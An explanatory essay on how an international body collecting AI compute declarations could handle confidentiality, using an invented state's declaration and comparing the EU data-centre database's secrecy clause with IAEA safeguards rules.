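# Confidentiality and disclosure rules for an international body that collects data on AI compute

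## What states would report about AI compute, and why it is sensitive

AI compute is the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems, along with the hardware that supplies it. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors designed mainly for AI work, such as the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Data centres, the buildings that house large computer systems, hold these chips by the thousand. US data centres of all kinds used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

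Governments that want some view of AI development tend to start with compute because it relies on physical chips, which can't be copied the way a trained model can. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that outsiders can detect large clusters, that owners can measure and report computing power fairly easily, and that only a few firms control key steps in making the chips. The paper includes an international registry of AI chips among possible policies, and its list of risks includes the leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information.

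A registry of that kind would need an international body to run it, and no such body exists yet. Each state would send the body a declaration, a formal report on what it holds. A permanent staff, the secretariat, would handle the declarations, and a governing board of member states would direct the work and make the political decisions. The body's confidentiality rules would determine who could see the information that Sastry and colleagues worry might leak.

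### What the data would be for

How much a state has to reveal depends on what the body will use the data for. For statistics, such as an annual figure for the world's stock of AI chips, one total per country would be enough. Someone has to add up that total from figures for individual sites, and the body has to decide whether it trusts the state to do so.

Grid planning requires more detail, because an engineer who knows only the national total cannot tell which substation will overload. Sattler (2026) complains of a lack of data on the number, size and location of data centres in *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. Sattler adds that electricity models also depend on when the demand arrives. Planners have little use for the name of the company that rents the chips.

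Checking compliance with an agreement requires the most detailed data, covering each site and sometimes individual computing jobs. Suppose several states had agreed to cap the size of AI training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how compliance might be checked. States report their chips, inspectors visit the data centres to count the chips, and security cameras then confirm that declared chips stay where they are. Each data centre would also keep a register of its chips' activity and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden run. The paper also discusses chips that attest to their own location remotely. These might reveal only a general area, but they would probably need better protection against tampering than current chips have.

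A body that states set up to check compliance with a treaty would hold much more data than it would need for statistics, and it would have to guard all of it. Data collected only for statistics would be far too little to check compliance.

### One declaration, line by line

Take an invented state, Varland, with three sites. All the figures below are invented too.

| Line | Harbour site | Inland site | Defence site |
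|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 40,000 Nvidia H100 | 12,000 newer, 6,000 older | 4,000 older |
| H100-equivalents | 40,000 | 31,800 | 1,200 |
| Location | street address | street address | an air base |
| Power capacity | 60 MW | 27 MW | 6 MW |
| Owner | local cloud company (60%), foreign state fund (40%) | US cloud company | defence ministry |
| Main users | one AI developer, with 70% of the chips | banks, hospitals, tax office | military intelligence |
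| Planned construction | none | 150 MW extension by 2028 | none |

An H100-equivalent is a unit that counts chips by their performance relative to one Nvidia H100. If a newer chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100 and an older one does 0.3 times, the inland site's 12,000 newer chips and 6,000 older ones come to 12,000 × 2.5 + 6,000 × 0.3 = 31,800 H100-equivalents, and Varland's total is 73,000. These totals are only as accurate as the weights of 2.5 and 0.3, and which of two chips performs better can depend on the task.

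Disclosing Varland's chip count would mostly harm its own government. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes frontier clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, so Varland's entire stock is smaller than one such cluster. A chip-exporting country that learned this would also know how badly Varland needs the next export licence. In talks on an AI agreement, the other delegations would know how little Varland has to offer. A state with a large lead would instead worry that rivals will see the gap and spend to close it.

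A public list of the chip models at each site would be useful to thieves. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), thieves could smuggle an H100 fairly easily, whereas some larger AI processors are much harder to steal. The list might also show that Varland holds chips that the exporting country had forbidden it to buy. Varland would want to hide that too, but it's much less clear that anyone should help it do so.

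The address of a large data centre is rarely much of a secret, even though location looks like the most dangerous item on the form. Brookings calls data centres costly to conceal, and Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes buildings that draw hundreds of megawatts "from fixed locations with known addresses". The apparent danger is physical attack, as on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. The strikes caused structural damage and power cuts, and the fire suppression systems added water damage.

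A declaration would add the link between an address and the rest of the form. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain facility for its role in supporting US military and intelligence operations. If that is right, who used the facility mattered more than its address. Capacity figures for each site would also help an attacker rank targets. Experts in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) warned that the Pentagon and other US security agencies have little slack to replace lost capacity, particularly in wartime.

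A site's power capacity can be used to estimate how many chips it holds. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a 60 MW site holds about 40,000 chips. A body that withheld chip counts but published megawatts by site would therefore protect very little. Details of the power equipment would be even more sensitive because, as Brookings notes, an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling.

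The owner line will often repeat what a company register already shows, but it matters more when a site's owner is foreign. Brookings warns that host states may gain leverage over American decisions if much of the US AI industry comes to depend on foreign sites. Varland's entry for the inland site would show a third country that pressuring Varland would also put pressure on a US company.

Disclosing the user line would probably harm a company. Rivals of the AI developer at the harbour site could estimate how large a model it can train, and a foreign intelligence service would know which building to get into. Getting in is easier where several companies rent space in the same building. Lawfare, a US national-security publication, recommends that companies handling frontier AI find out who their neighbours in a data centre are. A published user list would give them that information, but it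 would be just as useful to a spy renting space in the same data centre.

States would also report planned construction. Varland's 150 MW extension would add about 100,000 chips at the same 1.5 kilowatts each, more than the country has today, so a foreign government might well value this entry most. Competitors could use it to bid for the same land, grid connection or chip deliveries. Sattler reports that some owners hide planned locations for "security reasons and/or for competitive advantage". That secrecy can cost other people money, because many proposals are speculative, and a utility that builds power plants for data centres that never open will charge its customers for them.

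### Classified data centres

The defence site is the hardest case. Disclosing its details would expose a military target and its users. It would also expose weakness, since 4,000 ageing chips is not much for a military intelligence service. Even an entry reading "one classified site, details withheld" would confirm that there is a site to look for.

Varland could leave the site out and understate its total by less than 2%. That error would be acceptable for statistics, but not for checking compliance with an agreement. Scher and Thiergart assume that the likely violators are well-resourced states, and they point out that sites of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. If an agreement exempted classified sites, a state could hide a violation just by classifying the site where it took place.

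Counting the defence chips in the national total but leaving their site off the list would still reveal how many there are, because anyone could subtract the listed sites from the total. If the body publishes 73,000 for Varland, 40,000 for the harbour site and 31,800 for the inland site, readers can calculate that 1,200 are missing. To prevent this, the body would have to withhold a civilian entry as well or make the total less precise. The states with the most classified compute are also probably the ones whose participation matters most to any agreement, which gives them considerable leverage in asking for an exemption.

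### Secrecy, non-redistribution, aggregation and exceptions

People call data "confidential" under several different arrangements, so readers can easily think a proposal for one of them includes the others.

Secrecy depends on who can see the data at all. Varland's defence entry is secret if only three named officials can open it under a need-to-know rule. Such a rule limits access to staff who need that piece of data for their task. The entry stops being secret if a hacker copies the file, even if the rules still restrict access.

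Non-redistribution limits what the body may do with data it properly holds. The secretariat may use Varland's entries for its own work but may not pass them to other states, companies or the public. The governing board complicates this because its members are other states. Letting the board read individual declarations would give Varland's entries to its rivals, even if the entries were never published.

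Aggregation means that the body releases only totals or averages, so that individual entries stay hidden. It restricts what the body publishes but does not determine who within the body can see the entries. A body could publish only world totals and still circulate every declaration among its members. It could also follow a strict non-redistribution rule and publish no totals, which would leave the public with no information.

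A disclosure exception is a written condition under which the body may or must disclose otherwise confidential data. One obvious condition is misreporting, which means giving the body false or incomplete data, by mistake or on purpose. Without such an exception, a secretariat that finds 20,000 undeclared chips in Varland may have to choose between breaking its own rules and keeping quiet.

A promise to keep entries inside the secretariat makes honest reporting less risky for a state, so more states may report, and in more detail. But it also prevents outsiders such as grid planners, neighbouring governments and researchers from using or checking the entries. An error in Varland's declaration then goes uncorrected unless the secretariat catches it, and a deliberate lie is less likely to be caught. More detail does not resolve this trade-off, because a fuller file allows better checks but also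 does more damage if it leaks.

### Who collects compute data now

National authorities collect most of the official data, and they mostly measure electricity use. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, launched pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies running data centres (EIA 2026). In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted a mandatory annual survey, EIA (2026) explained that participation was voluntary.

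On 27 November EIA proposed a national version. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would start in 2027 and cover every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, about 1,400 respondents. EIA would collect the data by facility and publish them only in aggregate, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer, so it is unclear whether anyone will have to count AI chips.

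The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to one of its existing forms. It also reports that federal energy regulators approved a plan under which utilities must enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 50 MW is roughly 33,000 chips, while the EIA survey's threshold of 1 MW is roughly 670. All three of Varland's sites would fall under the EIA survey, but only the harbour site would appear in the register.

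Outside the United States, the European Union collects data from data-centre operators, and private researchers map sites from satellite images and cloud catalogues. As of December 2026, no international body receives confidential declarations from states about their AI compute. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes worldwide figures for data-centre electricity use. These include a projection of 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, but Voltgrid News points out that this number comes from modelling.

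Researchers have proposed bodies to fill the gap, but they face political opposition. The G20, a forum of large economies, held a ministerial meeting on technology in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September 2026. Stan (2026), *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reports that a White House official said beforehand that the United States would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that the US administration was still debating a domestic regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

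The ministers agreed to something milder than the United States wanted. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they undertake to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and to focus new regulation on novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They call on members to preserve national sovereignty in governing new technology, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The principles, which the G20 cannot compel anyone to follow, neither create a new regulator nor rule one out. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, therefore goes further than the ministers did, though the principles do lean that way.

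A body that only gathers declarations and has no power to write rules would not obviously conflict with those principles. The G20 ministers even backed voluntary access to "relevant non-sensitive data on global production capacity" in their accompanying statement, in a passage on industrial supply chains. That wording would not cover a compute declaration, because almost everything on Varland's form is sensitive, except perhaps the owner of the harbour site and the street addresses, which are already widely known.

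## The European Union's database of data centres

The European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, has collected figures on individual data centres since 2024 and publishes only totals and averages. This is the closest existing arrangement to an international compute register, because a body above the level of states holds data on particular sites and a law forbids it to pass them on. The two large differences are that companies file the reports instead of governments and that the purpose is energy efficiency. Operators worry about competitors and campaigners, whereas a state like the invented Varland would worry about other states.

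Two laws govern the database. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 sets out the general duty to report, and each member state has to write the directive into national law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which the European Commission wrote under a power given to it by the directive, fills in the details and applies directly in every member state. Most of the dispute over the database arises because the directive leans towards publication while the regulation leans towards secrecy.

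### Who reports, and what

Every operator of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report. IT power covers servers, storage and network equipment but not cooling. At Varland's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which included cooling, 500 kilowatts would run about 330 AI chips, so any site a compute body would care about is far above the threshold.

The first reports were due on 15 September 2024 and the second on 15 May 2025, and later reports are due every May. Each covers the previous calendar year. Operators report through a national scheme if their country has one, and otherwise directly to the Commission's database. Countries can also set stricter requirements than the EU's. According to the European Data Centre Association's guide *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), Germany has a lower threshold and requires reports by 31 March.

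The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence and civil protection, so Varland's air-base site would not have to report. The EU can accept this gap because nobody uses the database to check whether states are keeping an agreement. A site with both military and civilian customers would still have to report.

A full report has 31 entries: seven on the site, 18 on energy and sustainability, two on computing capacity and four on data traffic. Few of these entries match the lines of Varland's declaration.

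| Line in Varland's declaration | What an EU operator reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | server capacity on a general benchmark | nothing |
| Location | municipality code | number of sites per country |
| Power capacity | installed IT power and yearly energy use | national totals, and number of sites per size band |
| Owner | names and contact details of owner and operator | nothing |
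| Main users | nothing | nothing |
| Planned construction | nothing | nothing |

The database holds no count of AI chips. It measures server capacity with a benchmark called SERT. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected during the drafting that SERT does not capture the performance of accelerators, the class of hardware that includes AI chips. Installed IT power is a better guide to the size of an AI site. Operators also report how much spare power and cooling equipment they have, which would interest a saboteur more than a competitor.

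### What Article 5 publishes and withholds

Article 5 of the regulation determines who can see which data. The public can see figures for each country and for the EU as a whole: how many sites reported, how many fall into each size band, and their total installed power, energy use and water use. It can also see averages of four efficiency ratios. The Commission breaks these averages down by type and size of site, but within a country only for categories with at least three sites. That minimum does not apply to the national totals, so in a country with very few sites they might reveal a single site's figures. The top size band starts at 10 MW, so Varland's 60 MW harbour site would be in the same band as sites a fifth as large.

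Officials have wider access to the database. A member state can open every entry from its own territory, but the regulation gives it no right to see other countries' entries. The Commission can open them all. This may be the scheme's most useful feature for a compute body, because it would let the secretariat work with site-level data that rival states on its governing board could not read. States would have to trust the secretariat, however. EU members already trust the Commission with a great deal, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China trusting any common body that far.

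Paragraph 5 requires the Commission and the member states concerned to keep all information on individual data centres confidential. It classifies that information as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests" of owners and operators, and cites two older laws on public access. One covers documents held by EU institutions, and the other covers environmental information held by national authorities. Both laws let people request information and let officials refuse in order to protect commercial interests. An official would normally have to explain why releasing a particular document would harm a particular company, but paragraph 5 provides that reason in advance for every entry from every data centre.

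The regulation thus combines non-redistribution with aggregation. It has no need-to-know rule for the Commission's own staff and no disclosure exception, even for an operator that files false figures. However, the two older laws let the public interest outweigh commercial secrecy in some cases, so paragraph 5 may protect confidentiality less than it appears to.

### The conflict with the directive

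Annex VII of the Energy Efficiency Directive lists information that member states must require data centres to publish, site by site. The list includes the owner, operator, municipality, data traffic, and performance figures on energy, water, waste heat and renewables. Yet paragraph 5 makes much of this information confidential. EUDCA calls the two approaches "hard to reconcile" and tells operators that the outcome depends on how each country writes the directive into its own law.

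The Commission reasons in recital 12 of the regulation that everything operators report to the database must stay confidential, because the directive exempts information that the law protects as a trade secret and makes the database public only in aggregated form. This conclusion does not follow, since an exemption for trade secrets covers only the entries that are trade secrets, and a site's use of drinking water will rarely be one. Publishing only aggregated data in the database also leaves open what officials should do when somebody requests a single report. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, argues in Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection.

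The two laws can be read together, because paragraph 5 binds the Commission and the member states but not the operators. The preamble still says that an operator "should make public" its figures as well as submit them, so a company could publish on its own website what the authorities may not release. Microsoft already does something like this in Italy, where its *EU Energy Efficiency Datacenter Disclosure* offers a downloadable table of data under the directive and Italian law.

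On this reading, people's access to the data depends on where they live. Ireland had still not put the directive into national law in April 2026, according to the Irish outlet The Journal Investigates. In Germany, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the trade association Bitkom have lobbied to classify single-site data as business secrets, and AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* reports that they cite "harmonization" with the EU rules as a reason. They are therefore using a clause that restrains only officials to argue for releasing companies from their own duty to publish.

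### How the secrecy clause got into the regulation

The European Commission's first draft, *The first phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme* (11 December 2023), already limited publication to totals and averages. It also gave the Commission access to all the data and each member state access to the data on its own sites. But it contained no rule for requests about a single site, so such requests would have fallen under the ordinary access laws.

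A public consultation ran from that day until 15 January 2024. On the last day, DIGITALEUROPE submitted a paper containing a draft paragraph for Article 5 and a matching recital. Schmidt and Joyner, writing for the journalism network Investigate Europe in April 2026, reported that Microsoft had proposed an identical article and that the Commission then adopted it "almost word for word". AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaign on technology and lobbying, compared the texts. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* names Video Games Europe, whose members also include Microsoft, as a third group that asked for the change.

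The documents support this account. The sentence that puts the data into the commercial category is the same in DIGITALEUROPE's paper and in the law, apart from the formal way of citing other legislation. The Commission's only change to the preceding sentence was to remove efficiency ratios calculated from each site's figures, which DIGITALEUROPE had wanted kept secret along with the figures themselves. This mattered because the Commission's later rating label relies on such ratios.

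The industry group DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the authorities to erase each site's data within two years, but the regulation does not require this. The group asked for ten indicators to be removed, including floor area and data traffic, but eight of them are in the final text. Two of its members, the manufacturers Danfoss and Siemens, dissented from part of that list.

The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is true of its plan to publish only totals and averages, but the protection against access requests was new, and its wording came from industry. An anonymous official said that the Commission had analysed many comments on the topic and adopted a text reflecting them. The memorandum attached to the European Commission's *The first phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme* (2024) says only that the text changed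 after "certain comments" from member states and stakeholders. Some of the comments asked for the opposite, including those of the Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA), which wanted the Commission to release detailed environmental data to the public.

### The case for secrecy

Some of the industry's reasons for the clause are strong. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a competitor who knows the number of racks at a site could work out what hardware the operator uses and what services it sells. It also argued that the risk grows when someone can see all the indicators together.

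As a made-up example, suppose Varland's harbour site has 50 MW of installed IT power. Running at full power for a year, that equipment would use 50 × 8,760 = 438,000 megawatt-hours. If the operator reports using 219,000, the equipment ran at half its full power on average. A competitor could learn little from either the installed power or the energy use alone, but with both it can guess that the operator has spare capacity and may be willing to cut its prices.

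DIGITALEUROPE also warned that attackers could use energy and traffic figures to identify strategically important locations. Capacity figures in a compute declaration would create a similar risk. Many data centres rent space to other companies, and the landlord has to collect its tenants' figures before it can report them, so the tenants would be giving confidential data to another business. The regulation lets landlords gather the figures through an anonymous internal system, but EUDCA points out that nothing obliges the tenants to cooperate.

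These arguments for confidentiality are persuasive for installed power, server capacity and data traffic, but weak for refrigerants or drinking water. DIGITALEUROPE's paper cites a draft study for the Commission that had marked data storage, processing and traffic as non-public, and DIGITALEUROPE asked for similar guidance if the sensitive entries stayed in the law. Deciding confidentiality entry by entry would have met most of the industry's reasonable concerns, but the Commission adopted the blanket rule that the same paper also proposed.

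Some of the pressure for secrecy probably has little to do with trade secrets. DIGITALEUROPE warned of access requests "from competitors and NGOs", and AlgorithmWatch takes this as a sign that companies fear local opposition. They have some reason to, as *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) describes protests planned for November in 15 countries, where more than 100 groups wanted a moratorium on new data centres. A company suffers a commercial loss if it loses a planning dispute because the neighbours learn how much water it uses, but it's much less clear that the law should protect it from that loss.

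The Commission has a different argument, according to sources close to the matter cited by Schmidt and Joyner. If it published each site's data, operators might stop reporting even though the law requires them to. A future compute body would have the same worry about states, and it could hardly fine them.

Secrecy has not so far produced very complete reporting. Only 36% of eligible data centres, around 770, had reported by April 2026, which implies that roughly 1,400 had not. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the errors are spread evenly across sites, usable data cover about 29% of eligible data centres.

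The published totals are incomplete as a result. Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, gives the Commission's figures for 2025 as 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. Yet in its memorandum to the 2024 regulation, the Commission gave an estimate of 76.8 terawatt-hours for the energy consumption of data centres in the EU in 2018. That estimate may include sites too small to report, but the database still seems to miss most of the industry. Stanciuc also reports that electricity use grew by 26% and water use by 52%, with a warning that the data are incomplete. Some of that growth may just reflect more operators filing reports.

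The secrecy rule may have helped even though reporting was low, because reporting might have been lower still without it. There are other explanations for the low reporting. The directive leaves penalties to the member states, so EUDCA expected that operators would probably face none in countries that had not yet written it into law. Landlords also lacked their tenants' data. The European figures do show that a promise of confidentiality with weak enforcement was not enough to get most operators to report.

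### Requests in 27 countries and a complaint under the Aarhus Convention

Outsiders who want figures for a single site can estimate them or ask for them. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who studies AI's environmental footprint, told the journalists Schmidt and Joyner that "you typically have to bend over backward to come up with any numbers". Their article *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, gives their own estimates of energy, water and emissions for thousands of European projects. Such estimates now shape the public debate, and the Commission is not allowed to correct them with the real figure for any one site.

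Requests for the data have produced little. The Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed freedom-of-information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators, and asked the Commission for a sample of the whole dataset. Its *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes the result as "a wall of silence". According to Stanciuc, the newsroom also complains that officials made the little data they provided hard to read. The refusals were at least partly coordinated. Schmidt and Joyner obtained an email from early 2025 in which a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they were "obliged to keep confidential" everything about individual sites.

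In late September 2026, Lighthouse Reports complained to the committee that oversees compliance with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information and a say in environmental decisions. The EU joined the convention in 2005. In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), the newsroom accuses the Commission of violating the convention both in writing the law and in applying it.

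Article 4 of the convention allows an authority to refuse a request if disclosure would harm the confidentiality of commercial or industrial information, provided that the law protects this confidentiality for the sake of a legitimate economic interest. But authorities must disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment, even if it is commercially sensitive. They must also interpret every ground for refusal narrowly and take into account the public interest in disclosure.

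Directive 2003/4, one of the two access laws that paragraph 5 cites, applies the same rule on emissions to national authorities. The exemption that paragraph 5 relies on has therefore never covered emissions.

How much of the database this opens depends on what counts as an emission. Operators have to report how much energy comes from back-up generators, which mostly burn diesel on site, so anyone with the figure could estimate the exhaust. Waste heat could plausibly count too, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and operators report how much of that heat is reused. Grid electricity is harder to classify because any emissions come from power stations elsewhere. The water a site takes in is not an emission.

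For entries like water, the complaint has to rest on the general duty to weigh secrecy against the public interest. The clause treats every figure from every site as confidential, which leaves officials little room to weigh the two, and this looks like its weakest point. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the compliance committee and said he could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, considers the clause "clearly in violation" of the convention. The article quotes no scholar who defends the clause, and the Commission declined to respond on the record, so the public legal argument has been rather one-sided.

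The committee was due to decide in November 2026 whether the complaint was admissible. Even a complete victory for Lighthouse Reports would not remove paragraph 5, because the committee can find a breach and recommend changes but cannot annul an EU law.

### The rating scheme of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission released its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). From summer 2027, labels will grade individual data centres from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power. These labels will be the scheme's first public information about named sites.

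The label shows ratios, though, which don't indicate a site's size. The energy efficiency grade depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A site that uses 12 gigawatt-hours, 10 of them for IT, has a PUE of 1.2, and so does a site that uses 1,200 gigawatt-hours, 1,000 of them for IT. The March draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) would give both sites a B.

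A compute body might find this attractive because it could publish something about each site without revealing how much computing power is there. The protection fails if an outsider already knows one of the two quantities. For example, a grid company that meters the larger site's 1,200 gigawatt-hours could divide by 1.2 to learn how much electricity the site's IT equipment uses.

People who live near a data centre mostly want to know its total consumption. Lighthouse Reports says in its complaint that the choice of ratios over actual consumption "has no basis in technical constraints" and favours the industry. The trade association CCIA also objected on the day of adoption, in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Its point about geography is fair, since a site in Finland needs less cooling than one in Spain and will tend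 to have a better PUE for that reason alone.

The secrecy clause appears to have survived. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, to ask that it be deleted, as Joyner and Schmidt report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026). The Commission was then revising the 2024 regulation and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact. After the revision was adopted in September, the campaign group WeMove Europe was still urging people to write to MEPs about Article 5, paragraph 5. Its *Write to MEPs* (2026) gives 9 November as the deadline for members of the Parliament's industry committee to object.

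Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months to object, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. They can reject a delegated regulation but can't amend it, and rejection in Parliament takes a majority of all members. Opponents of the secrecy clause there would have needed more than 300 further votes and would have had to give up the new labels as well. Neither institution seems to have objected by the late-November deadline.

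The Commission is consulting the public on minimum performance standards for data centres until 14 December 2026, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Lighthouse Reports expects the Commission to base the standards on the indicators in the database, which most of the people it is consulting are not allowed to see.

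## Confidential declarations at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has collected confidential declarations from governments for more than fifty years. States tell it how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where, and its inspectors check the figures on site. The Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). A compute body that checked compliance with an agreement would resemble the Agency more than the EU's database, because in both, states would make the declarations, rival states would sit on the governing board, and the purpose would be to catch cheating.

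The Agency calls these checks safeguards. States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each signs its own agreement with the Agency, based on a 1972 template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). Specialists call the template INFCIRC/153, after its document number.

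### From a fuel factory to Vienna

Suppose that Varland also has a factory that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The operator measures its stock and gives the figures to a national authority, which sends them to the Agency. Krawec (2026) writes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the inventory list shows the type, quantity, form and specific location of the material, along with any changes since the last list. Krawec suggests a confidential hardware list from AI companies as the equivalent.

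Inspectors then check whether the numbers add up. Say the factory started the year with 2,000 kg of uranium, received 900 kg and shipped 870 kg. It should have 2,030 kg left. If the count finds 2,027 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for, and the Agency has to state that amount with the limits of accuracy. If the measurements could be off by up to 5 kg, the missing 3 kg would not be a sign of diversion, the Agency's word for using material for weapons or for unknown purposes. A competitor could learn from the same figures how much fuel the factory sold that year.

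The template limits what the Agency can ask for to the minimum it needs. If a state regards design information as particularly sensitive, paragraph 8 also requires inspectors to be prepared to examine it on the state's own premises. The state doesn't have to send the information to Vienna as long as inspectors can return to examine it again. This keeps the information out of the Agency's files, so it can't leak from them. Varland could use the same arrangement for the network plan of its harbour site or for the list of companies renting chips there. But analysts at headquarters couldn't easily compare such a document with later evidence, and a state in a dispute with the body could stop letting inspectors in to read it.

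Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1997) reproduces the model text, which the Agency's Board approved in May 1997. Under Article 7, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercially sensitive information during a visit. These arrangements must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can therefore influence how inspectors look at a site, but it cannot cite a trade secret to stop them from checking it.

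Companies that own nuclear plants have no agreement with the Agency and depend on their governments to protect their secrets. When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, decides what to send the Agency, it considers both the owner's competitive position and the US commitment to cooperate with the Agency. It may send the Agency information that it withholds from the American public. This seems sensible, because a company with a good reason to hide its figures from competitors may have a much weaker reason to hide them from an inspector.

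### Who may read the declaration

Paragraph 5 of the template contains the main confidentiality rule. The Agency may not publish anything it learns through the agreement or pass it to "any State, organization or person". It may give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the Agency's work under the agreement requires. Article 5 of the IAEA's standard agreement has the same wording in treaty form.

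| Reader | What they may see | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | specific information that their safeguards duties require | paragraph 5 |
| Board of Governors | specific information, as far as the Agency's work requires | paragraph 5 |
| The public | summaries of nuclear material, if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree | paragraph 5 |
| All member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly | the Board's report of non-compliance | Article XII.C of the Statute |

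Staff also have a personal duty of secrecy under Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty. They may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their official duties. This duty is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector who finds undeclared uranium in Varland can report it to the Director General, who heads the staff, without breaking the rule. The same article bars staff and the Director General from taking instructions from outside the Agency.

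Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the Agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. Article 15 does not set a penalty for a leak, provide compensation for the injured state, or specify who would investigate an accusation against the Director General.

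The drafting history suggests that states wanted stricter secrecy in return for more intrusive inspections. When the Board discussed the wider access in 1996, it insisted on strict confidentiality for the information received and for the whole verification process. The secretariat described its existing rules in March 1997. The Board generally endorsed them but asked for improvements, and there was widespread support for bringing in outside experts. These demands do not establish that governments would have refused the wider access without stricter secrecy.

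One practical protection worth copying is that internal guidelines keep environmental samples anonymous while the laboratory analyses them. These samples, which include swabs, can reveal traces of undeclared work. By the end of June 1997 inspectors had collected baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells, the shielded rooms for handling very radioactive material, in 26 states. A compute body could likewise remove the site's name from chip records before giving them to an outside specialist. This would probably work less well than it does for environmental samples, because a very large cluster might be identifiable from its size alone.

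The Agency's analysts compare Varland's declaration with inspection results, open sources and information volunteered by other states, which can include intelligence. Article 10 of the Protocol requires the Agency to tell Varland what it did there within 60 days, to pass on results about any inconsistency it raised within 30 days, and to send its conclusions every year. The Agency and Varland therefore have a good chance of finding an honest mistake in the declaration without anyone else hearing about it.

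### What the Board and the public receive

The Board of Governors has 35 member states, and the Statute reserves ten of the seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The countries best able to exploit a nuclear secret are therefore nearly always on the Board. A compute body with the same rule would seat the United States and China, and both could read Varland's entries whenever the secretariat thought the Board needed them.

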